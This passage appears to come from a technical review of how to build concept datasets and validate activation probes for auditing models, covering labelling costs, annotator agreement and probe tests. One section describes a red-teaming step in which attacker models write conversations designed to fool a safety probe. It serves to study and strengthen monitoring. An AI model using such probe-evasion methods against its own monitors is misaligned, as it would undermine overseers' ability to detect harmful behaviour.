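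The instruction may also have little effect on some prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no labels with a number that measures the model's attention to the instruction.

The researchers tested each direction by adding it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and checking whether the answers then expressed the concept. The pass rate depended heavily on where in the prompt they took the training activations. At one formatting token near the end, 74.5% of the fears passed, but two tokens later only 10.3% did. Moods passed more often at the later token (99.0%) than at the earlier one (72.5%).

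The original study always used the later token, which gave an average of 49.3%. Choosing the token with the most attention to the instruction at each layer raised the average to 78.2%. After adding graded labels and a better choice of layers, about 95% of the concepts passed. An auditor who had read only the later token could have concluded that the model has no usable direction for most fears, even though the examples were adequate and the problem was the reading position.

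### The Toronto method

The Toronto group designed its method to prevent label leakage, which occurs when the label can be predicted from something other than the concept. For example, if the positive examples are all long and the negative examples are all short, a probe can get a perfect score by measuring length.

The researchers refined each definition in two or three rounds. They had GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used throughout, write examples without showing it the draft definition. Each researcher then labelled the examples independently, using both the draft and their own intuition. If they had relied on a feature that the draft didn't mention, they added it to the draft. The final definition of ambition was "a character's desire to achieve a goal, higher status, or result", with the condition that the character pursues it through effort, skill or courage.

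Next, the researchers needed sentence structures that had nothing to do with the concept. They took passages of one to three consecutive sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of books. GPT-4o removed fragments, stray chapter numbers and passages that weren't mainly about people. This left 30,000 templates, which can be reused for other concepts.

For each template, GPT-4o wrote a positive and a negative example that copied the order of subjects and verbs but not the meaning. In one template, Miss Anstice says with decision that she wants the girls to understand something. In the positive example for ambition, Jake confidently announces that he is aiming for a million followers this year, while in the negative one, Sarah posts with certainty that she needs her followers to see something. Both have a short quotation, a speaker and a manner of speaking, so a reader can't tell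 from the structure which one is ambitious. To vary the subject matter, the prompt switched between eleven settings, such as sport, politics and music, after every five examples.

GPT-4o then relabelled everything using a separate prompt. The researchers revised this prompt until GPT-4o's labels matched more than 90% of at least 360 human labels.

| Concept | Human-labelled examples used for the check | Relabelling accuracy | Examples in the final dataset |
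|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 360 | 98% | 11,854 |
| Envy | 471 | 93% | 15,350 |
| Democracy | 600 | 92% | 10,270 |
| Investigation | 500 | 92% | 8,296 |

Four people labelled the examples for ambition and envy, and the researchers dropped those without clear agreement (37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy). The 98% and 93% figures therefore apply to the easier cases. Only one person labelled the examples for the other two concepts, so the researchers had no way to tell which of those examples were doubtful.

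The researchers kept a pair only if the relabelling prompt gave its two examples opposite labels. This stops a probe from linking a template's structure to a label, because every structure appears once with each label. It should also remove many labelling errors. Suppose GPT-4o wrote 90% of the pairs as intended, and both examples in each remaining pair have the same true label. If the relabelling is 92% accurate and its errors are independent, about 78% of the pairs survive, and both labels are correct in about 97% of those.

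The last filter removed any pair that named the concept or a close synonym. It searched for word stems, such as "ambit" and "aspir" for ambition. The stems for envy were "jealous" and "env", and "env" would also match "environment" if the filter checked only the beginning of each word.

### What the Toronto probes detected

The researchers trained linear probes on seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the probes' accuracy for the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B, using the activations at the last token. For the smaller probes, they first compressed the activations to 20, 40 or 80 numbers.

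| Layer | 20 parameters | 40 parameters | 80 parameters | 4,096 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 (last) | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

A probe this small can't memorise thousands of examples, so the concept must be fairly easy to read from the activations. The 80 parameters don't include the compression step, but the researchers derived that step from the templates without labels.

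They also trained probes on randomised labels and on randomised input text, and accuracy fell to around 50% in every layer of every model. This shows that the probes needed a real link between text and label to succeed, but it can't rule out leakage. Shuffling the labels breaks their connection to giveaway words as well as to ambition, so a probe that relied entirely on those words would also fall to 50%.

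Another result suggests that some leakage remains. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the words in an example before the first layer, when each vector depends only on the word itself. A probe on this average was 87% accurate. Like the bag of words in AxBench, the probe could use only the examples' vocabulary, which the templates had not equalised, although they had equalised the structure.

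Longer texts were a better test of whether the model's processing matters. GPT-4o wrote 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, and only the two sentences that linked the paragraphs expressed the concept. The last-token probe's average output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below it in the others. A probe on the running average of the words did not show this pattern, because two sentences hardly change the average of a whole story.

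The researchers acknowledge that the training and test examples came from the same writer model and prompts, so the accuracy may not hold for other text. They also checked only a sample of the examples against their templates.

### From generated text to other conversations

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested how well probes trained on generated conversations work on 14 test sets drawn from existing data, such as medical transcripts and chatbot conversations. The probes read the activations of Gemma-3-27B-IT and covered three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote up to 590 training conversations per concept.

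A general prompt gave the writer model only the concept and one example. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets. The ranges show the AUROC across the four writer models.

| Training data | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 590 conversations, general prompt | 0.84–0.90 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.67–0.79 |
| 590 conversations, detailed prompt | 0.93–0.95 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.71–0.93 |
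| Conversations from the test sets' own sources | 0.98 | At least 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last row shows that the activations contain the necessary information, so the gap comes from the training text. Writing more of the same text doesn't close it. Probes trained on generated examples of the same kind as the test set levelled off at 0.84–0.96, compared with 0.99–1.00 for probes trained on examples from the source itself. With Llama-3.3-70B and the general prompt, the score for following instructions even fell, from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

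These test sets are partly artificial. Many of the negative examples for following instructions are standard refusals, paraphrases or rewrites by a language model, added to real questions. The high-stakes sets also leave out situations with middling ratings. The gap could therefore be larger on ordinary traffic, which contains more doubtful cases.

Another 2026 study, *How Much is Left?*, found that how well probes transfer depends on the direction. It trained probes to predict how many tokens a model had yet to write, and compared each with a constant guess of the test dataset's median. Probes trained on natural language and tested on artificial tasks beat this guess in 10 of 18 cases. Probes trained on artificial tasks and tested on natural language beat it in none of 22 cases. The artificial tasks included counting, which is much further from ordinary text than generated conversations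 are, so this result is only a loose guide to concept libraries.

### How many examples a concept needs

Checkervarty also measured how many generated examples a probe needs to reach half of its total improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes and harmful but 164 for following instructions.

Instruction-following is no harder to learn than other concepts within a single kind of conversation. Probes trained and tested on one kind needed only about 7 to 11 examples for every concept. But the kinds of instruction-following failure have little in common. Training a probe on unjustified refusals doesn't help it recognise an answer that contradicts a document, whereas training it on high-stakes medical notes does help it recognise a high-stakes chat.

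A builder can estimate this in advance by training a probe on one kind of generated example and testing it on the others. If K is the number of kinds and T is the average AUROC of these tests, a mixed dataset needs roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. If the kinds are interchangeable, T is 1 and so is R. If they don't help each other at all, T is 0.5 and R equals K. For following instructions, with six kinds and T = 0.80, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.20 = 3. For high-stakes, with four kinds and T = 0.98, it gives 1.12. The measured values were about 5 and 1. The estimate is rough, but it does show which concepts need more examples, and it requires no real traffic.

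### Stock phrases and stereotyped cases

Writer models reuse phrases. The Toronto group told GPT-4o to avoid obvious words such as "collective" when writing about democracy, but one of the five positive examples in its paper includes the phrase "collective progress". Three of the five contain the word "community", and two mention "civic engagement". A filter for the stem "democra" misses all of these. Checkervarty filtered generated conversations by their wording and shape, but the results didn't change, so the problem probably isn't limited to a few obvious words.

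Writer models also tend to write typical cases. *What are They Thinking?* prints six positive examples for ambition, of which two are about gaining followers and two about start-ups. This is partly because the prompt's list of settings includes social media and entrepreneurship, but none of the six shows a quiet or disreputable ambition. Changing the setting does not necessarily change the form that the ambition takes.

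Checkervarty's transfer tests suggest that generated examples are more alike than they look. The table shows the AUROC of probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds from the same source.

| Source of the conversations | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Existing datasets | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

For all three concepts, detectors transferred more easily between kinds of generated text than between kinds of real text. This is probably because medical notes and chats written by the same model share patterns that real notes and chats don't. A builder who tests only on generated text will therefore overestimate how well a detector generalises.

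### What the writer model doesn't think of

A writer model can't produce a form of the concept that it doesn't recognise. In the Toronto datasets, GPT-4o both wrote and relabelled the examples. If it doesn't recognise a subtle form of envy, that form won't appear in the positive examples and may appear among the negative ones. The human labels can't reveal the omission because people labelled only what GPT-4o had written.

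With detailed prompts, Checkervarty's high-stakes probes averaged 0.96–0.98 on chatbot conversations and medical texts but only 0.82 on records of AI systems using software tools. The choice of writer model also matters, and the largest isn't always the best. The probe for following instructions reached 0.93 with examples from DeepSeek-V4-Pro but 0.71 with examples from Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. For harmful replies, examples from the two models gave almost equal results.

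Checkervarty compared several remedies. In the red-teaming test, attacker models wrote conversations meant to fool the probe over ten rounds, a judge labelled them, and the probe was retrained on the labelled conversations.

| Remedy | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instead of general prompt | +0.03 to +0.11 | −0.03 to +0.03 | +0.14 to +0.18 for three of the four writers |
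| Red-teaming | +0.05 | Less than +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Mixing several writer models | Better | No effect | Worse |

Red-teaming never beat the best set of examples from an ordinary prompt. The largest improvement came from showing a language model some real conversations of the required kind and having it write new prompts based on them, which raised the AUROC on individual test sets by up to 0.23. Even with only a few real examples, it is therefore worth using some to guide the writer model and keeping others for testing. For behaviour that has never occurred in practice, no such examples exist, so a good score on generated text remains the only evidence.

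### Concept lists taken from sparse autoencoders

Generated examples also depend on the quality of the concept list. A list of SAE labels contains only concepts that the SAE separated and a language model could describe, and the descriptions can be wrong. In AxBench, the feature that had the concept as its label scored 0.695, while the feature that best matched the labelled examples scored 0.917. So for many concepts, a different feature fitted the label better than the feature the label was written for.

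Feature absorption can cause a mismatch between a feature and its label. A writer model given the label "starts with S" would include "short" among its examples, although the feature that Chanin and colleagues studied didn't respond to that word. The resulting dataset is a sound test for the concept as described, but it no longer represents the feature. This is mostly an advantage for an audit of named concepts, because errors in the labels don't carry over into the examples. However, the list of concepts still comes from the SAE, so it lacks any concept the SAE failed to separate.

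AxBench's lists remain in use. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) combined Concept16K with a later version to train a method for steering language models. The training and test sets contain different concepts, but the same instructions appear in both. Success on the internal test therefore shows that the method can handle new concepts, but Jafari and colleagues had to use outside benchmarks to test whether it also works with new kinds of request.

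## Who labels the examples and what it costs

A language model can write an example for a fraction of a cent, but a person needs several seconds to check it, so in a large library people's time costs far more than generating the examples. The builder must pay for five kinds of work, which grow at different rates.

| Work | What makes it grow |
|---|---|
| Choosing the concepts and defining them | Number of concepts |
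| Finding or writing examples | Concepts × examples per concept |
| Labelling | Concepts × items, if someone judges every concept on every item |
| Checking the labels | Size of the sample × people per label |
| Relabelling after a definition changes | Changed concepts × items affected |

Builders can easily forget to budget for changes to a concept's definition. Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts are labeled "flattery", and the builder then decides that sincere praise doesn't count. Labelers have to reread only those 500. If the builder widens the definition instead, they have to reread the other 9,500. So it is usually cheaper to start with a broad definition and narrow it later.

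### Judging every concept on every item

Labels are dense if every item has a judgement for every concept. With 1,000 concepts and 10,000 texts, dense labelling takes 10 million judgements, or about 28,000 hours at ten seconds each. A library with ten times as many concepts and ten times as many texts needs 100 times as many judgements.

Large collections are therefore sparsely labelled. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta collection with 5.2 million images and 4 million phrases. Labelling every image for every phrase would take about 21 trillion judgements. The collection has 146 million, or about 28 per image.

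In a sparse collection, such as the partly labelled parts of Broden, a missing label doesn't show that the concept is absent. When Carion and colleagues combined several pictures into one for training, they therefore used only collections where such gaps were unlikely. Positive-only labels, like those in Atlas, are worse for an auditor, who can't measure false alarms without confirmed negatives.

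Sparse labels also hide which concepts occur together, such as "striped" and "outdoors", so an auditor can't check whether a detector for one partly responds to the other.

One compromise is to label a small random sample of texts for every concept. For 1,000 concepts and 200 texts, this takes 200,000 judgements and shows how the common concepts overlap. It gives little information about rare ones, since a concept found in 1% of texts would appear in only about two of the 200.

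### How Meta labelled four million phrases

Meta built this collection, SA-Co, to train SAM 3, which takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture. The researchers first built an ontology, a hierarchy of things that can appear in pictures. They picked broad Wikidata entries such as "Human" and "Mammals" by hand and added everything beneath them, which produced 22.4 million nodes in 17 categories.

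That number is a poor measure of how many concepts the ontology contains. About 11 million nodes are individual humans, 3.1 million are artworks and 1.7 million are insects and crustaceans, while only 2,700 are furniture and household goods. The researchers used the ontology to find under-represented concepts, search for pictures of them and generate negative examples.

Each picture then went through the same steps:

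1. One model wrote a caption, and another extracted noun phrases from it.
2. A segmentation model outlined the objects that seemed to match each phrase.
3. In mask verification, a checker accepted or rejected each outline.
4. In exhaustivity verification, a checker decided whether the accepted outlines covered every matching object.
5. If any were missing, a person corrected the outlines by hand.

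People could also reject a phrase that was too vague to outline, such as "it", or one they still weren't sure about after looking it up.

| Phase | Who did the checking | Images or videos | Pairs of image (or video) and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 1.2 million | 4.3 million |
| 2 | People and AI verifiers | 2.4 million | 122.2 million |
| 3 | Mainly AI verifiers | 1.6 million | 19.5 million |
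| 4 (video) | People | 52,500 | 134,300 |

The AI verifiers were versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 that the researchers trained on the human decisions from the first phase. They took over steps 3 and 4 so that people could concentrate on corrections. The researchers also retrained SAM 3 repeatedly on the new data, which improved its proposed outlines.

Much of the growth in the second phase probably came from negatives, which make up 88.5% of all the image pairs. The software found hard negatives by looking up related concepts in the ontology. For a picture of a grey Siamese cat, it could propose "tabby cat", "dog" or "Chihuahua". A language model generated others, naming things that look similar. The software kept a phrase only if the current version of SAM 3 wrongly outlined something for it. In a test with shorter training runs, adding 30 hard negatives per image improved the model's ability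 to recognise whether a phrase applied, raising its score from 0.44 to 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Where the time went

Carion and colleagues timed four ways of labelling the same pictures of food and drink. They had not trained SAM 3 or the verifiers on this subject. The table shows the seconds of human work per pair.

| Method | Phrase present | Phrase absent | Usual mix |
|---|---|---|---|
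| A person outlines everything | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| A person starts from proposed outlines | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People do the two checks and the corrections | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI verifiers do the checks, people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Showing people the proposed outlines saved only four seconds on average. Splitting the job into simple questions saved far more time, and adding AI verifiers then roughly doubled the speed. The verifiers helped mostly by confirming that something was absent, which is also most of the labelling work in a concept library.

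The verifiers were about as accurate as people. They agreed with the majority of the other human checkers on 77.7% of outlines, compared with 75% for a person. For exhaustivity, the figures were 81.1% and 81.8%. But they first required a lot of human work. At 50 seconds per pair, the first phase would have taken about 60,000 hours, although its everyday phrases were probably quicker to check than unusual foods. In a new subject area, the exhaustivity verifier also needed thousands of new human labels to match people.

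### Phrases that people understand differently

Even a short phrase can be ambiguous. "Mouse" can mean an animal or a device, people disagree about what counts as "large", and a "mirror" may or may not include its frame. For the most carefully labelled part of the test set, three annotators worked on each pair independently, without seeing SAM 3's output. The researchers kept all three answers and compared the model's output with whichever matched it best, so the model wasn't penalised for choosing a different reasonable meaning.

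The researchers also measured agreement between annotators, using a score out of 100 that combines presence and outlines. Two annotators chosen at random scored 55.5, while the best-matching pair for each phrase averaged 76.2. Part of this gap comes from selecting the best pair, since the best of three pairs usually scores higher than a random one.

Most of the disagreement was about outlines or the number of objects. Random pairs scored 0.87 out of 1 on whether the phrase applied at all. This is reassuring for an auditor whose probes need only "present" or "absent" labels, but less so for one who matches units to outlined areas.

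### What an auditor could reuse

SA-Co was built to train a segmentation model, so it has many phrases with few examples of each. Only 11.5% of its 146 million image-phrase pairs are positive, an average of about four positive images per phrase. Tětková and colleagues usually used 200 per concept. An auditor could get more examples per concept by merging related phrases, such as different kinds of bus, or by running SAM 3 on more pictures.

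Meta released the model and a test set with 207,000 phrases. The part labelled by three annotators has only about one positive pair for every two phrases, so the test set is better for checking an automatic labeller than for fitting probes. The method for finding hard negatives may be more useful, since it works with any hierarchy and any detector.

SAM 3 handles only simple noun phrases, and without further training it has trouble with specialised concepts such as aircraft types and medical terms. For safety reasons, Carion and colleagues also trained it to return no matches for subjective descriptions of people, such as "a smart person". SAM 3 therefore can't supply labels for an auditor who wants to check for social bias by testing whether a model associates such descriptions with certain faces.

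### The price of a generated library

Text examples are much cheaper to produce. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of generating 144 training examples with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at about $0.008 per concept. At that rate, generating 144 examples for each of the 16,000 concepts in the paper's larger set, Concept16K, would cost about $128.

The set would contain 2.3 million concept-example pairs. Checking them at five seconds each would take one person 3,200 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. Wu and colleagues saved money by using the same negative texts for every concept, but this doesn't reduce the checking. Someone still has to judge each text separately for each concept, because a text about a bank robbery may be a good negative for "orbital mechanics" but not for "crime".

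Five seconds is also optimistic. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid six people to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. In the main round, 18 hours of paid work produced 6,650 judgements, or about one every ten seconds, for comments with a median length of 14 words. At that speed, and at about $16 an hour including the recruitment platform's fee, checking Concept16K once would take about 6,200 hours and cost about $100,000. It would probably take longer and cost more, because many of its examples are much longer than 14 words.

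Careless work raises the price further. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports a nominal price of $40.98 per 100 examples from crowdworkers, compared with $68.75 from local students. But the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers. If all 41 crowdworkers had done equal shares and received full pay, 100 usable examples would have cost about $93.

### Labels from models and labels from people

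Hakimi and colleagues paid $0.083 per comment for human labels and $0.001 for GPT-5.2 labels. Small classifiers trained on 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28, did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. They judged both groups of classifiers against human labels.

The wording of the task had a large effect on the labels. In a pilot, people who answered one general question about hostility often disagreed with each other. The final version asked first whether the comment mentioned immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of comments as hostile when given a single question, but 21.8% when given the same two questions as people, close to the 21.7% in the human test set.

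Comparing a model with one person's labels can be misleading, because people also disagree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α corrects agreement for chance, so perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. The correction is important for rare concepts, because reporting only raw agreement can hide complete disagreement about which texts contain them. Suppose two people each label 5 of 100 texts as sarcastic but never choose the same one. They agree on 90% of the texts, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so α is about −0.05.

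Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models label 100 texts per concept. The three researchers labelled the same texts, following the same instructions. The table compares their results with those of two smaller studies, which used kappa, a similar measure.

| Task | Between people | Between models and people |
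|---|---|---|
| Seven political concepts with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64, leaving out the weakest model |
| Seven political concepts with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44, leaving out the weakest model |
| Checking links in texts about car features, from *Auto-Features* (2026) | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Coding spoken stories in Mandarin, from *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) | 0.87 | 0.79 for the best model |

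In the political texts, models and people had trouble with the same cases. Where two of the researchers agreed, the models matched the third about 81–89% of the time, compared with about 65% where those two disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from unclear texts or instructions rather than from errors by the models. They acknowledge that a trained team might have agreed more, since the researchers had no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases.

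Agreement also depends on the type of concept. Human agreement was 0.75 for "taxes" but −0.02 for "emotive rhetoric", which is no better than chance. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with evaluative language. The human annotators trained for a semester, but agreement was still too low to use either their labels or the models' to train classifiers. For such concepts, a cheaper annotator doesn't help until the definition is clearer.

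A better definition can greatly improve agreement. Nakamura and colleagues added clearer rules and advice on mixed cases to the definition of one concept, whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement between people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with people reached 0.54–0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

### When only experts can judge

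Specialist concepts cost more because few people can label them. Suppose a doctor costs $150 an hour and needs one minute per clinical note. Labelling 144 notes would cost $360 for one concept and almost $1 million for the roughly 2,700 medical concepts in Atlas. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Croxford and colleagues in which language models cut the time needed to evaluate clinical texts by 96% compared with human experts. If labelling allowed the same saving, the total would fall to about $39,000.

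In a smaller example, the best model labelled all 64 Mandarin transcripts for 0.66 yuan, or about ten US cents. A smaller model on rented hardware cost 50.61 yuan, took 38 hours and agreed with human annotators much less (0.53). Neither model agreed with the annotators as closely as they agreed with each other.

The trade-off is similar for images. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use those to answer. On some of the three datasets, concept labels from vision-language models differed considerably from the datasets' own labels. The models they tested are now old.

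A small number of expert labels can correct many of these errors. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to extend expert labels from a few images to similar ones. With labels for as little as 1% of the images, this method predicted concepts more accurately than vision-language models alone. It also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, which helps in choosing what the expert should label next.

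### Where people should spend their time

Concepts need clear definitions before labeling starts, because an unclear definition makes every label that depends on it unreliable. Spending half an hour on each of 16,000 definitions would take 8,000 hours, so a language model has to draft most of them. Several models can then label a few texts for each concept, and people can revise the definitions that produce the most disagreement. In the political texts, disagreement between models was about three times as high where people disagreed as where they were unanimous.

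People also need to check a random sample, since the models may all make the same mistake. Checking 1,000 random labels takes less than three hours at ten seconds each. If 5% are wrong, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points. The sample gives a good estimate of the error rate for the whole library but can miss serious problems limited to a few concepts. If every label were wrong for 100 of the 16,000 concepts, the overall error rate would rise by only about 0.6 points.

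Finding the concepts with high error rates requires checking each concept separately. If 30 randomly chosen labels for a concept contain no errors, its true error rate is probably below 10%. Checking 30 labels for each of the 16,000 concepts would take about 1,300 hours. For 200 high-stakes concepts, such as deception or self-harm, one person could check all 144 examples of each in 80 hours. Having three people check them independently would take 240 hours of work in total.

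Having people relabel only the items about which the model was least confident can save much of this time. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites a 2021 study that cut costs by 50–96% this way. For high-stakes concepts, people should also check some of the model's confident labels.

The evidence is mixed on whether checkers should see the model's label. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer without it. But *Double Triangle Annotation* describes a study in which seeing the label saved no time and made people more likely to accept it. The Toronto group left the intended label out of its relabelling prompt to avoid the same bias. Hiding the label from human checkers is worth the extra time for the random sample, which is meant to measure the model's errors.

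Rare concepts need a different approach, because a random sample will seldom include them. If a behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. The builder can have a model search a much larger collection with a low threshold, and then ask people to judge the candidates. This produces confirmed positives and many hard negatives, but the builder still won't know how many cases the search missed.

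## Checking that the detectors find the concept

Correct labels don't guarantee that a detector has learned the concept. For example, a detector trained on pictures of horses may respond to grass, because most of the horses are standing on it. A detector should pass six tests before an auditor uses its results.

| Test | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out examples | The detector memorised its training examples |
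| Hard negatives | It responds to things that usually accompany the concept |
| Randomised labels | The probe can learn almost any labels, or relies on a pattern other than the concept |
| A second dataset | It depends on the peculiarities of one collection |
| Repeated training | The result depends on which random negatives it happened to get |
| Intervention | The model doesn't use the direction |

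The first five tests take little compute once the labels exist. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes that intervening on every layer takes far more compute than running probes on every layer. It therefore makes sense to intervene only on detectors that have passed the other tests.

### Accurate detectors that miss the concept

The 148 object detectors of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues averaged 81% accuracy on held-out images, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then built a second set of detectors that were wrong on purpose:

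1. They trained an ordinary probe for a concept, such as "horse".
2. They ran it on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it mistook for horses.
3. They trained a second probe to recognise those 50 pictures.
4. They tested the second probe on real horses.

The second probe was trained without any pictures labelled "horse", but probes trained this way still averaged 74%. Their directions were also close to those of the ordinary probes, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet".

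Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that often appear with the concept. Their experiment shows that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has learned the concept, but it may exaggerate the problem. The researchers used the first probe to select the second one's training pictures, so the two probes' directions would be somewhat similar even if the first had learned the concept well. Some of the misclassified pictures may also show cows or other animals that look like horses.

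Visualisations support the main conclusion. The probe for "car" responded to roads and vegetation, and the probe for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly as a sign of open sky. Probes that gave a feature the same weight at every position were less likely to rely on the corners. The probes had still learned something about their concepts, since moving the activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

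A horse detector may respond to meadows rather than horses. Hard negatives, in this case pictures of empty meadows, reveal this fault if the auditor reports the results on them separately. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 horses and raises false alarms on 5 of 100 random pictures. Its accuracy is 92.5%. If it also raises false alarms on 60 of 100 empty meadows, its accuracy on the horses and meadows is only 65%.

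### Randomised labels

A flexible probe can score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, measured this with control tasks, in which every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels have no meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The researchers defined selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

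A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points. A probe with 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points, so its result is more informative despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective, and that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

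*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of control tasks because they give a word the same label every time, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights, and accuracy dropped substantially. Control accuracy therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe, so selectivity is most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

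A newer kind of control tests whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to success. A probe could do well by recognising a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. For the controls, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

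The same idea can expose label leakage in a concept library. Suppose half the texts are medical notes and half are chats, and a concept occurs in 90% of the notes and 10% of the chats. A probe that detects only the genre is 90% accurate. If the auditor shuffles all the labels, the control probe's accuracy falls to about 50%, and the real probe looks good by comparison. But the control can still reach 90% when the labels are shuffled within each genre, which shows that genre alone could explain the real probe's accuracy.

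### One network explained with two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much an explanation depends on the probe dataset. They explained one network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden.

They used three methods. The first predicted the network's answers from each picture's concept labels, the second was Network Dissection, and the third was TCAV. The table gives examples from the first two.

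| What they explained | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| The answer "hockey arena" | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| The answer "corn field" | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Neuron 239 | Pool table | Horse |
| Neuron 384 | Washer | Bicycle |
| Neuron 9 | Plant | Potted plant |

Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with both datasets, and 60 of them received very different names. When they checked a neuron against the name from the other dataset, the intersection over union was usually below 0.04, too low to count as a match. Some neurons may respond to several unrelated things, which would make both names correct, but the low scores suggest that this doesn't explain most of the differences.

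For TCAV, they took 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both ADE20k and Pascal, and compared the concept activation vectors (CAVs) from the two datasets. The detectors worked well on their own data, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular. The paper gives their average cosine similarity as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a table. The table's averages don't match the five concepts it lists, so they presumably cover all 32, which makes 0.087 the safer figure, though both figures support the same conclusion.

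Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents explain the results. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Such a dataset is difficult to build for a language model trained on much of the web, so an auditor should at least train each detector on one source and test it on another.

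The auditor should also compare the directions from two halves of the same source. If those are nearly perpendicular too, the cause may be too few examples rather than a difference between the sources.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the answer

An explanation such as "the network recognised a bathroom because it saw a toilet" assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers on the features of a standard image network. They measured average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above the others, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts could be compared.

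The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are meant to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that contributed most to its explanation, including "toilet" (39.9%) and "shower" (18.8%). Each of the ten scenes examined had at least one concept among its top five that scored lower than the scene itself.

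Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the answer. This rule may be too strict, because a network could combine several weak signs of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a reliable judgement. But a low score is still a good reason to leave a detector out of the audit. It can mean that the network doesn't represent the concept, that the labels are poor, or that the concept has too few examples, and an auditor can't tell which from the score alone.

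### How much a direction changes between runs

Kim and colleagues retrained each CAV many times because the direction depends on the choice of random negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, worked out how quickly this variation shrinks. They kept the positives fixed and drew N random negatives. For the difference of means, the variances of the direction's components add up to

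Var(v) = tr(Σ) / N,

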